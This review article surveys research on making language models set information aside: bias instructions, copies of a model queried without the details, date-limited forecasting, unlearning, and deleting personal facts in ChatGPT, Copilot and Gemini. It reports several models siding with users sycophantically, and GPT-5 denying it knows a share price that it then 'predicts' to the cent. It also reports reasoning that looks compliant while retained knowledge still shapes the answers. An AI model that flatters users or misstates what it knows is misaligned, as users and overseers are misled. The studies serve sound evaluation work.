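The best reasoning models largely answer direct questions about a single replaced value correctly. Guo and colleagues replaced one value 256 times and asked for the latest in 36 scenarios. GPT-4o answered 3 or 4 correctly, depending on the answer format, while DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 34 and GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all 36. On planning tasks with changing requirements, GPT-5, Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5 each chose the best option in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. The remaining answers were all missing or unusable.

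Wang and Sun, whose tests ended in May 2025, found that reasoning before answering generally didn't help. That conclusion no longer holds for questions about one value, but streams that update many keys remained harder for some newer models. Chattaraj and Raj gave each model a score that adds up its accuracy across all loads, with a maximum of about 188. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 170.3 and GPT-5 only 99.2. The reasoning model o1 scored 22.0, which is what a model would score if it answered every question correctly with 3 values per key and none correctly with 10 or more. Such a sudden drop may be due more to how o1 produced its output than to interference.

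Guo and colleagues also found a task that stronger models often failed. They wrote logs of 2,048 operations that moved parcels or software builds between 16 slots, and asked what was in one slot at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18 of 40, though Opus ran out of room to answer in 9 of the cases it failed. Both were right every time when they received only the final contents of the slots. The model has to work out the current state step by step, which is much harder than ignoring old values, so the failures don't show that proactive interference caused them.

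A small pilot suggests that models can answer correctly without the old entries being removed. At first, Sol answered none of the four cases correctly and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered two. Both models answered all four correctly when the researchers kept the full earlier log and added a correct list of the contents before the last 512 operations. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Chattaraj and Raj repeated Wang and Sun's five prompts, so it is unknown whether an order to forget works any better on these newer models.

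## Telling a model to ignore a person's race, gender or opinion

Unlike an outdated deadline, a loan applicant's race is accurate information, but a bank may still want decisions that don't depend on it. A model that has already read the application would then have to work out what it would have decided without that detail. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) calls this counterfactual self-simulation and tests it on Qwen2.5-7B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Telling the models to ignore race and gender moved their answers further from those they gave when the details were missing. The remedy that worked was to put the question, without the details, to a fresh copy of the same model.

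### The same decision with and without the details

The test used 65 short scenarios that each end in a yes-or-no decision about someone, such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship. "Yes" always favours the person. Christian and Mazor adapted the scenarios from DiscrimEval, a set of 70 that researchers at Anthropic published in 2023. They dropped five, including one where "yes" meant permanently suspending the person's account. They also rebuilt every scenario from a fixed template, because the original versions for different races often differed in wording and even in spelling mistakes.

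Each of the 65 scenarios described the person as male or female and as Asian, Black, Hispanic or white, which makes 65 × 2 × 4 = 520 prompts. Another 65 prompts left out both details and used "they", and the answers to these, the blind answers, are the clean baseline. It is easy to rerun a model's decision with one fact removed, which is impossible with a human recruiter.

For each prompt, Christian and Mazor recorded how likely the model was to answer yes or no, and expressed this as log-odds:

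log-odds = ln(P(yes) / P(no))

Log-odds of 0 mean that yes and no are equally likely, and log-odds of 2 mean about an 88% chance of yes. The distance from the blind answer is the absolute difference between the log-odds with and without the details. GPT-4.1's probabilities varied noticeably between calls, so its figures are averages over 50 calls. The table shows the mean distance for each condition.

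| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The details and no further instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| An instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| A question about what it would have decided had it not known | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A rewrite without the details and a request to imagine never having seen the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

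A distance of 1.34 separates a 50% chance of a yes from a 79% chance. Near 0% or 100%, the same distance is a much smaller change in probability. Moving from 99% to 99.99% is a distance of 4.6, about the same as GPT-4.1's average distance when told to ignore the details, yet the answer is almost certainly yes both times. The distances therefore don't measure how many decisions changed.

Neither model said in its own words that it had ignored anything. Christian and Mazor wrote the start of Qwen's reply, which in one condition included the words "ignoring gender and race, my answer would be". Someone who saw only that reply would take it for the model's own claim. GPT-4.1 answered only yes or no. The study recorded the instruction and the effects that persisted after it.

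### How bias can shrink while the answers get worse

With no instruction, both models favoured some groups over others. The three instructions reduced these differences somewhat, but both models still favoured Black people under each one. Qwen's preference for women also persisted, and grew slightly when the model was told to ignore the details or to estimate what it would answer without them.

Group bias can fall while the distance from the blind answer (the one given without race) rises, because group bias measures only the difference between applicants of different races. Suppose a model's blind answer to a loan application has log-odds of −1, or about 27% yes. With race included, the log-odds are 1 for a Black applicant and 0 for a white one, so the gap between them is 1 and their average distance from the blind answer is 1.5. After an instruction to ignore race, the log-odds become 3.1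 and 2.9. The gap shrinks to 0.2, but the average distance grows to 4, and the model approves about 95% of such applications for either race, compared with 27% when it isn't told the applicant's race.

These numbers are invented, but the real answers also shifted toward yes. Qwen was more likely to say yes under all three instructions than in the blind condition, and so was GPT-4.1 when told to ignore the details. Asking a model what it would have decided without knowing the details pushed answers toward yes mainly in scenarios where the blind answer was no.

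An average can also hide changes in opposite directions, as in Shnaidman's tests. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured men of all four races, by 0.67 on average. When asked what it would have decided had it not known, it favoured women by 1.95. Qwen slightly favoured women for the same scholarship, but favoured men by 1.19 when told not to discriminate.

Some of the added distance may have nothing to do with race or gender, because the words "if you didn't know" might make a yes more likely even when there is nothing to ignore. Christian and Mazor compared every condition with blind scenarios that used the ordinary question, and they report no run that added the instruction to a blind scenario. The differences between groups are better evidence that race and gender still affected the answers, because all eight versions of a scenario came with the same instruction.

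Even without an instruction, a large distance need not indicate prejudice. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the person's race, gender or age in the original DiscrimEval scenarios and compared the effect with that of paraphrases that altered about as much of the text. In two Llama 3.1 models, none of the 14 changes moved the answers reliably more than a paraphrase did. Describing the person as Black instead of white raised the larger model's log-odds by 1.00 on average, but rewording the scenario also had large effects.

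This doesn't refute Christian and Mazor's evidence of group bias, because Yang and colleagues used different models and, on these scenarios, tested how far the answers moved but not in which direction. They did test direction on short biographies of professors and nurses, and found a clear bias in two Qwen3 models. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which was rarely enough to change the answer.

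### Rewriting the scenario in the same conversation

Christian and Mazor also gave the models a clean text. The user presented the full scenario and asked for a version without race or gender. The researchers supplied a correct rewrite as the model's reply, so that a poor redaction could not affect the result. The user then told the model to imagine that it had never seen the original and to think only about the rewritten scenario.

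After the rewrite, Christian and Mazor found no reliable differences between groups. However, the answers were still further from the blind ones than when the models got no instruction. GPT-4.1 said yes too readily, while Qwen said no too readily. The models had the same text that produced the blind answers, but they also had the original and a conversation about rewriting it. Either could have shifted the answers. Separating their effects would require a run in which the original never mentioned race or gender. In Shnaidman's experiments, a neutral summary usually restored a model's answers, but the summary replaced the old conversation, so the model no longer saw it.

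### Asking a copy that never had the details

Unlike a person, a model that has been given an applicant's race can consult a copy of itself that hasn't, if it has a tool for sending prompts to a fresh copy. The copy has the same weights but receives only the prompt, so it cannot use a detail that the prompt leaves out. Christian and Mazor gave both models such a tool and described it as a way to test how they would respond without the previous context.

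The models called the copy in at most 3% of cases when they had no instruction about bias or the scenario didn't mention race or gender. When told to ignore those details, Qwen called it in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. When asked what they would have decided had they not known the details, Qwen called it in 8% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 35%. They almost never called it when told not to discriminate, although a blind opinion would have been just as useful.

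The prompts that the models wrote for their copies were often not fully blind:

| Left in the prompt to the copy | Qwen, told to ignore | Qwen, asked "if you didn't know" | GPT-4.1, told to ignore | GPT-4.1, asked "if you didn't know" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Gender, stated outright | 16% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Gendered pronouns | 78% | 65% | 33% | 18% |

Some calls described the scenario but left out the question, as if the copy could see the rest of the conversation.

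To test how the models would use a properly blind answer, Christian and Mazor wrote the redacted prompts themselves and gave each model its copy's answer to the redacted prompt. Both models usually adopted that answer. Under all three instructions, the final answers were closer to the blind ones than the models' answers were without any instruction or copy, and no group had a significant advantage.

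This result shows that the models followed the copy's verdict, which is only part of what the remedy requires. A model that always repeated that verdict would have scored a distance of zero by construction. In actual use, the model would first have to decide to call the copy and then remove the right details, and both steps often failed. The model making the final decision also still has the person's race in its context and can overrule the copy. Christian and Mazor suggest instead replacing the original conversation with the redacted one and continuing from there. That would be context removal, and no model with access to the removed details would remain to overrule the decision.

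### When the detail is which side the user is on

The same method can be used to study sycophancy. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, for example between roommates who disagree about washing up, and gave the models both sides' accounts in full. They changed only the order and the labels, calling one account "my side" and the other "their side" and then swapping the labels. If the labels didn't matter, the model would support the same party each time.

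The measure is how much the log-odds in favour of a party rose when that party was the user. With no instruction, the average rise was 16.10 for Qwen and 9.34 for GPT-4.1. Qwen's average stayed above 11 whether it was told not to be sycophantic, to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if it didn't know. GPT-4.1's average fell to between 2.5 and 6.6 with the last two instructions, and to −5.94 when it was told not to be sycophantic. The negative figure means that GPT-4.1 tended to side against the user, so the user's identity still affected its verdicts.

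For the blind version, Christian and Mazor replaced the labels with random letters, such as "Person D" and "Person Q". This also turned a first-person claim into a third-person one, and *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier work in which models yielded more to first-person opinions. When the models could decide for themselves whether to call the copy, they used it poorly. Qwen almost never called it, while GPT-4.1 called it in roughly 20% to 70% of cases, most often when nobody had asked it to avoid bias. Many of the calls contained too little information for the copy to give a useful verdict.

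When the researchers supplied a properly blind verdict, GPT-4.1 adopted 83% of the verdicts that favoured the user and 76% of those that didn't. For Qwen the figures were 94% and 89%. The study also gives Qwen's overall rate as 85%, which can't be right if the other two figures are, because an overall rate must lie between them. Sycophancy fell well below the lowest level reached with instructions alone, but some remained in both models.

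The evidence doesn't establish Christian and Mazor's conclusion that the models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic", siding with the user despite having seen the unbiased verdict. The words "my side" were still in the context, so whatever had biased the model's answers before could have biased them again. GPT-4.1 overruled 24% of the copy's verdicts against the user, but also 17% of its verdicts for the user. Sycophancy can't explain the latter, so the evidence of bias is the difference between the two rates. The procedure still leaves a written record of both verdicts, so an overseer can see when a model departs from its copy, whatever the reason.

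Users can get some of the benefit without a tool by not telling the model which side they are on. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes a ChatGPT user who now asks open questions "without any hint of preferred response".

### People find it hard too

People who learn how something turned out tend to think it was always likely, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, had 90 people estimate the chances of different outcomes, such as a hurricane growing stronger or weaker after scientists treated it with a chemical. People who read the actual outcome and were asked to answer as if they did not know it gave it an average chance of 58.9%, compared with 49.8% without that knowledge. When those who had read the outcome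 saw the scenario again without it, their average fell to 49.2%, even though they had learned the outcome only minutes before. They did better than the models given a rewritten scenario, but the models still had the original text in their context, while the people no longer had the outcome in front of them.

Mazor, Firestone and Phillips (2026), in *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, showed 1,001 adults the solution to a game of Battleship or Hangman and asked them to play as if they hadn't seen it. Other participants could not tell the pretend games from real ones, but the pretenders' choices were more stereotyped. When the word was a fruit shown as "_A_A_A", 90% of real players guessed B or N, the missing letters of "banana", compared with only 29% of people who knew the answer was "papaya". Many pretenders avoided P, which would have given them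 away, but did not realise how quickly they would have thought of "banana".

### What two models can establish

Results from two models show that an instruction to ignore a detail can fail, and can even push answers further from those given without the detail, but they don't show how common this is. Both models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, and both had to answer in a single word without reasoning first. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) points out that forced-choice tests also miss differences that appear only in open-ended replies. It proposes further training to teach models when a demographic detail is relevant.

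Christian and Mazor argue that larger models will still have the problem, because the model being simulated grows along with the model simulating it. This argument would hold if a model had to reproduce its whole computation to predict the answer it would give without knowing the person's race, gender or opinion. But a model may be able to predict a yes or no answer with much less computation, and training can improve models' predictions of their own answers.

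*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) supports the main finding with a test of five other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models scored Japanese CVs that were identical except for the candidate's first name. On a 10-point scale, women scored 0.16 points higher than men on average. An instruction to disregard name and gender completely did not reliably change this gap, which was then 0.14 points. The researchers tried only one wording of the instruction.

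Similar instructions have failed on a different task. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), models rated how aversive a task was, and gave lower ratings after using a tool described as providing relief. When the models were told to treat that wording as cosmetic, the effect stayed about as large in two of the four, Gemini and Grok.

Hoffstedde and colleagues also used a filter to replace every name with a placeholder. This removed nearly all of the gender gap because it made the male and female versions of each CV identical. The filter had no general effect on the scores of the four models they could analyse. The fifth, GPT-4o, refused 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder. Removing names may not be enough with real CVs, where hobbies or languages can hint at a candidate's background.

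## Telling a model to forget events after a date, and training it to forget

Asking a fresh copy of a model for a blind opinion doesn't work for something the model learned in training, because every copy has the same weights. Researchers who test how well models forecast can't ask about the 2024 US presidential election if the model has already read who won, so some of them tell the model to use only knowledge from before a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, call this simulated ignorance and compared it with the true ignorance of a model whose training ended before the event. The instruction removed only about half of the advantage that nine models had on questions whose answers they could have learned. Developers can also change a model's weights to make it forget, but the model may still hold the information after it stops giving the answer.

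### Scoring forecasts on both sides of the cutoff

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training data ends. Li and colleagues measured forecasts with the Brier score, which for one yes-or-no question is:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the probability the model gives to "yes", and y is 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if no. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

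Knowing the outcomes greatly improves a forecaster's score. Suppose a forecaster gives ten events a 70% chance each, and seven of them happen. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but their average Brier score (lower is better) is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. Someone who already knew the outcomes and gave 95% to the events that happened and 5% to the others would score 0.0025.

Li and colleagues took 477 questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. The answers to 201 of them came out before the earliest cutoff among the nine models, April 2024, and the answers to the other 276 came out after the latest, January 2025. They told every model to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023 and asked each question three times. If the instruction worked, the models should have done about equally well on both sets:

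gap = average score on later questions − average score on earlier questions

Without the instruction, the models did much better on the earlier questions. The instruction closed 48% of this gap overall. It closed 91% in business, leaving a gap of 0.010, but only 33% in politics and geopolitics, leaving a gap of 0.111. Li and colleagues suggest that events heavily covered in the news are harder for models to set aside. That is plausible, but they did not measure the coverage.

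### Clean reasoning with the advantage still there

Li and colleagues also had the models write out their reasoning before giving a probability. GPT-4o then checked the reasoning for anything that nobody could have known before 2023. On a sample of 36, it agreed with human checkers 94% of the time. Three of the nine models were reasoning-optimized, meaning their developers had used reinforcement learning to train them to reason at length before answering.

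| Models | Reasoning that passed the date check | Gap when answering directly | Gap when reasoning first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three reasoning-optimized | 98.8% | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Six others | 98.2% | 0.064 | 0.067 |

Almost all the reasoning looked compliant, but the advantage on earlier questions remained. Reasoning before answering did not reduce it, and the reasoning-optimized models had larger gaps.

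Reading a model's reasoning is not enough to tell whether knowledge of later events influenced its forecast. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to forecast whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by the start of 2024. It wrote that such ceasefires are historically rare, put the usual chance at around 10–20%, and answered 4%. The reasoning mentions no later event, and a careful forecaster might also have said 4%. But knowing that there had been no ceasefire could have lowered the number without appearing in the text. This kind of influence can be detected only over many questions, by finding that the forecasts are more accurate than the model's forecasts of events it can't know about.

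The results don't establish Li and colleagues' view that reinforcement learning teaches models to build acceptable-looking arguments for answers they already have. The three reasoning-optimized models may have retained more of the outcomes, which would also widen the gap. A better test would compare the same model before and after its reasoning training. The study also did not record whether any model claimed to have forgotten anything, so it covers only the instruction to forget and what the models retained.

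### Were the later questions just harder?

The two sets contained different questions, so the later ones might have been harder for everyone. Human forecasters on Metaculus found them about equally hard, scoring 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one in the first two weeks after each question opened. Li and colleagues compare this difference of 0.011 with a gap of 0.13 for the models. The 0.13 seems to be the gap without the instruction, because the gaps with it were all between 0.064 and 0.097. Even the smallest of these is about six times the human difference.

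However, the human forecasters could read current news. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would have to predict events in 2025 using only information available at the start of 2023, at least two years ahead. The earlier questions were at most about 15 months ahead, so even such a model might do worse on the later set.

Comparing the models on the same questions avoids this difficulty. Li and colleagues looked at questions from the last three months of 2024, after GPT-5.1's cutoff of September 2024 but before January 2025, the cutoff they used for DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. On questions from after both cutoffs, DeepSeek did slightly worse, at 0.23 against 0.21. DeepSeek was therefore ahead only where its training could have covered the answers. Each model's scores also worsened sharply around its own cutoff, by about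 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek.

This makes it unlikely that harder questions explain the whole gap, but comparing two models can't show how much of it comes from retained knowledge. The models differ in far more than their cutoffs, and DeepSeek may be better at the topics that happened to come up in those months. Li and colleagues don't give the number of questions in this comparison, so it's also unclear how much of the gap is due to chance. DeepSeek might have known only the run-up to an event, such as the October polls, and not the result, but this matters less because the instruction ruled out those polls too.

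The cutoff dates are a bigger problem. Jia (2026) audited 15 models in *HindsightBench* and found that their knowledge could end up to eight months before the developer's stated cutoff. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, close relatives of the models in Li's comparison, on financial facts. By their measure, both models' knowledge ended in the third quarter of 2024. If this were also true of news events, DeepSeek would have had few of the outcomes to draw on, and its lead would need another explanation.

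The ideal comparison would use two models that differ only in when their training data ends. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, 2026) describes a series of models with up to 4 billion parameters, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, each trained only on text available by then. Such models provide a clean baseline because they were never trained on later events, but they are still too weak for this comparison. Qian and colleagues tested three families of smaller point-in-time models, including *DatedGPT* (2026), and found that their accuracy was close to chance both before and after their cutoffs.

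### Direct questions and indirect influence

A date instruction works much better when the question asks directly about a later event. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three models and counted a success when the instruction made a model switch to the answer that fitted the earlier date. The success rate was about 82.5% for direct facts, such as who is president, but 19.2% when a later event affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model told to answer as if its cutoff were 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, as planned. The pandemic, which the question doesn't mention, delayed the Games to 2021.

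Reasoning models did far better on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in about 71% of cases, compared with about 14% for DeepSeek-V3. A difference between the tasks explains the apparent conflict with Li and colleagues' finding. On the indirect questions, a model can use the knowledge it was told to forget to work out the right answer. For example, it can reason that the pandemic began after 2018 and therefore answer 2020. Such reasoning doesn't help when the model has to give an honest probability for an event whose outcome it knows.

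Prompt wording can help too. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B restate its cutoff and then recall relevant facts from before that date before answering. This raised its success rate from 72.0% to 89.5% on questions about whether a historical event had ever occurred. The correct answer under the cutoff was always "no", so part of the gain could come from the model saying no more readily. In the remaining tenth of cases, the model still used knowledge from after the cutoff. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning was less reliable, and it halved GPT-4o's success rate on indirect questions, from 50.5% to 25.1%.

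Mentioning a date can even prompt a model to use what it knows of later events. Jia gave models economic data for particular months and asked for market predictions. When the data came with its date, many models were more pessimistic about crisis months, relative to calm ones, than they were without the date. When Jia attached a false date, the pessimism depended on the false date rather than the data. Both effects appeared in all six models from 2026 and in four of the five from 2025, but in none of the three from 2024 where Jia could measure them.

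### Denying knowledge of the right answer

Qian and colleagues recorded whether models claimed to know an outcome as well as whether they predicted it correctly. They collected 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as inflation rates and month-end share prices, and had models predict each one by choosing from a short list of values. Each value was listed twice, once with the claim "I already know the outcome" and once with "I do not know the outcome". In one condition, the question began with an instruction to assume that it was the end of the previous month and to answer as the model would have then.

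| Model | Claimed to know, no date given | Claimed to know, told a past date | Correct, no date given | Correct, told a past date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 1% | 76% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 4% | 43% | 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% | 0% | 41% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% | 46% | 44% | 43% |

The facts used to measure accuracy excluded most of those that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value, and guessing would have been right about 27% of the time on the rest. Telling the models to answer as of a past date almost eliminated claims of knowledge in three of the four, but did not change their accuracy. The fourth, DeepSeek, claimed to know slightly more often. When GPT-5 had to answer as of 31 December 2020, it denied knowing Intel's closing share price for January 2021 but "predicted" $55.51, which was correct to the cent.

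It would be unfair to call these denials lies, because the instruction was to answer as one would have on that date, when nobody knew the price. But anyone who believes the model really doesn't know the price will mistake a remembered price for a forecast.

Denials were also unreliable when no date was involved. When asked simply to recall each value, GPT-5 said it did not know many of them, but it picked the right value for 61% of those when given options to choose from. This may partly reflect low confidence, since people can also often recognise an answer they wouldn't have claimed to know.

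### Training a model to refuse and training it to forget

Li and colleagues left open whether changing the weights would work better than instructing the model to forget. The baseline for machine unlearning is a model trained from the start without the unwanted data. Retraining a large model for every deletion request costs too much, so developers usually train the existing model a little further until it stops giving the unwanted answers. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) argues that many of these methods shouldn't be called unlearning. They teach a model to refuse, make certain sentences less likely or replace one answer with another, without aiming for a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the data.

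A model may answer "I don't know" because it lacks the information, or because further training has taught it to give that reply. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, uses the term "honest ignorance" for a reply that matches what the model still knows. It reports that methods that train a model to refuse leave the knowledge in place, while methods that only suppress the right answer lead models to invent another. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) reports that unlearned models may contradict themselves when a question is reworded or followed up. Despite the paper's title, inconsistent answers are not evidence that a model intends to deceive.

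In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught invented facts to small models and, as a baseline, trained matching models on the same material without those facts. They then applied several unlearning methods to the models that had learned the facts. Methods that trained against particular sentences mostly suppressed only those sentences, and 77–87% of the resulting models still showed knowledge of the facts when the wording changed. Methods that altered the weights more directly also worked on new wording, but they damaged knowledge that the models were supposed to keep.

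Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, found a similar split in a Llama 2 model that had learned a set of news articles. A common unlearning method lowered its score for reciting the articles from 56.3 to 0.3 out of 100, but its score on questions about their content fell only from 63.7 to 41.3. The correct answer could sometimes be recovered even when the model answered wrongly. Asked what year the entertainer Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John's stag party, the model answered 2004, but a probe of its internal activity gave the correct year, 2005.

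After a little more training on a small part of the forgotten articles, the recitation score rose from 0.3 to 41.5. Some of that rise may have come from the articles used in this training, but the model was clearly not in the same state as one that had never read them. An earlier paper, *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (Zhang, Choshen and Andreas, 2024), studied skills instead of facts by training models to answer at random. On some tasks the models' accuracy fell to near chance, but a probe could still read the correct answers from their internal activity. A probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model would use it in an ordinary reply.

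### Facts that fade while a model learns something else

Models also lose facts without anyone trying to remove them, because learning new material disturbs earlier learning. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a small Qwen3 model 20 invented facts, one after another. When the training only repeated each fact in a fixed form, the model by the end correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts.

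They then looked at 54 cases in which the model failed every question about a fact, and measured how likely it still found a sentence stating that fact:

share kept = (log-probability now − log-probability before learning) / (log-probability just after learning − log-probability before learning)

If the log-probability of a fact rose from −30 to −10 when the model learned it and later fell to −16.2, the model would have kept 13.8/20, or 69%, of the gain, which was the median in the 54 cases. The model could no longer use these facts, but their log-probability had not fallen back to its level before the model learned them. The model's wrong answers usually didn't look like ignorance, since 69% of them (the matching figure is a coincidence) contained a fact it had learned later.

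The result is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than the probes are. O'Neill and colleagues used only one sentence per fact and say that they have not shown the facts to be recoverable. The model may also have come to assign higher probability to sentences of this general kind, including those stating facts it had never learned. Measuring some unlearned facts in the same way would show how much of the 69% is specific to the learned ones.

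Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, ran a control of this sort with private information. They used GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, and 100 email addresses from the published correspondence of the energy company Enron. After the model had learned the addresses and then trained on unrelated text, it gave 42 of them correctly. Further training, with no real addresses supplied, raised this to 63. The researchers made the same changes to the weights of a matching model that had never seen the 100 addresses. It gave 13 correctly both before and after, presumably because some work addresses are easy to guess from a name. Subtracting those 13, the number of addresses the first model had retained rose from 29 to 50.

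Five other models also recovered addresses, with gains of 6 to 21 per 100 across all six. The effect weakened sharply when the private facts were random pairings, so it may not extend to facts like passwords.

The recovery also nearly vanished when the researchers used an explicit unlearning method instead of unrelated training. Further training raised the share of correct addresses only from 71.0% to 71.3% after moderate unlearning, and left it at 32.0% after stronger unlearning, but these models were still giving out many of the addresses. The further training was also a milder test than the one Reisizadeh and colleagues used, which included some of the forgotten text.

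## Asking ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini to forget a personal fact

A fact that a user mentions in conversation should be easier to remove than one a model learned in training, because it exists as text that software can delete. In August 2026, Ohrimenko tried to remove personal facts from ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Gemini, using a different method for each, and all three used the information again afterward. Copies of a fact build up as a conversation goes on, some in replies that never state it outright. Ohrimenko also built a chat system that finds and deletes those replies, which worked well in tests on small models.

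### Three demonstrations

ChatGPT, running GPT-5.6 Sol, mentioned the fact again right after the user asked it to forget. Copilot did the same even though the user had also deleted the saved memory, because the fact was still in the chat.

In the Gemini demonstration, the user deleted individual messages rather than asking Gemini to forget, and Gemini did not claim to have forgotten anything. The user, who was outside France, told Gemini to rely only on what they shared in the chat, and then wrote "I live in Paris." When the user asked about a nearby river, Gemini answered that the Seine runs through Paris. It then advised against swimming in the Seine and recommended three museums, including the Louvre. The user deleted the statement about Paris, Gemini's acknowledgement, and the question and answer about the river, after which the word "Paris" no longer appeared in the chat. But when the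 user asked for a job application paragraph naming a preferred city, Gemini wrote "my preferred location is Paris".

These are single demonstrations, so they show that the failure can happen but not how often. Gemini probably inferred the city from the remaining replies about the Seine and the museums. To confirm this, someone would have to make the same job request many times in chats with no earlier reference to Paris. Ohrimenko reported the behaviour to the companies, which acknowledged the reports.

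### How a fact outlives the message that stated it

Ohrimenko works through a similar conversation with gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. The user writes "I live in Paris" (message 1), and the model replies "Got it. You're in Paris" (message 2). Deleting both messages removes the outright statements, but a reader can still work out the city from two of the model's later replies, messages 4 and 8.

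Old facts can persist even when the software passes only the latest messages to the model. Ohrimenko tested a sliding window of five messages. To write reply 8, the model received messages 3 to 7, without message 1. Reply 8 still revealed the city, because the model had written reply 4 with message 1 in view, and reply 4 was still in the window. If later replies keep repeating the clue, the fact can survive long after the original message has left the window.

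Saved notes and summaries can carry a fact into chats that begin months later. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) found that models could recover a deleted secret from a surviving summary, but not once the software had also removed or rebuilt every summary that drew on the deleted message.

### Which messages have to go

Ohrimenko calls a reply "tainted" by a message if the model had that message in its context when it wrote the reply. A reply is also tainted if its context included another tainted reply. The dependence set of a message m, written Dep(m), contains m and every reply that it tainted:

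Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(r₁) ∪ Dep(r₂) ∪ …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are all the replies that the model wrote with m in its context. The same rule then applies to each of these replies, and so on until it reaches replies that were never in the context for another reply. The table shows the result for message 1 in the eight-message conversation, depending on what the software gave the model.

| | Full history | Last five messages | Selected messages |
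| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Context of reply 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Context of reply 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Context of reply 6 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 | 5 |
| Context of reply 8 | 1 to 7 | 3 to 7 | 1, 7 |
| Dep(message 1) | {1, 2, 4, 6, 8} | {1, 2, 4, 6, 8} | {1, 2, 4, 8} |

With the five-message window, reply 8 is tainted through replies 4 and 6, although message 1 was no longer in the model's context. With selected messages, the model wrote reply 6 from message 5 alone, so reply 6 can stay. Ohrimenko also gives the smaller set, {1, 2, 4, 8}, for the five-message window. This appears to be a slip, because reply 6 was written with message 1 in context and belongs in the set even if it has nothing to do with Paris.

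The definition also explains what went wrong with Gemini. "I live in Paris" was message 3 in that chat. If Gemini received the whole conversation each time, Dep(3) was {3, 4, 6, 8, 10}. The user deleted messages 3 to 6, which left replies 8 and 10, about swimming in the Seine and about the museums.

This definition covers only what the model wrote, so user messages are never tainted. If the user had later mentioned running beside the Seine, deleting "I live in Paris" would leave that remark in place, although it is just as revealing.

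But the rule also deletes many replies that contain no trace of the fact. Ohrimenko accepts this in return for a guarantee, but notes that some applications could settle for deleting only the replies that the message influenced most. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) proves such a guarantee for long-term memory. If the software treats everything the model saw as a source of what the model wrote, nothing that remains after a deletion can depend on the deleted message. The proof assumes that the user's messages are independent, so it doesn't cover a user who gave the same fact twice. It also can't cover what the model learned in training, or copies that left the system before the deletion.

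The price of this guarantee depends on how much the model reads before it writes. Suppose users delete a random share p of their messages, and a note in memory draws on f messages. The note survives only if none of its sources goes, so:

chance that the note survives ≈ (1 − p)^f

If deleting a message also erases every note based on it, a note based on 4 messages has a 96% chance (0.99⁴) of surviving when users delete 1% of messages, while one based on 130 has a 27% chance. In tests by Ameur and colleagues, deleting 1% of messages erased 3.8% of the notes a model had written from four messages at a time, but 73.0% of those written from whole sessions. The software can have the model rewrite the lost notes from the surviving messages, which requires extra calls to the model.

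### DeLLM, a chat system that tracks its sources

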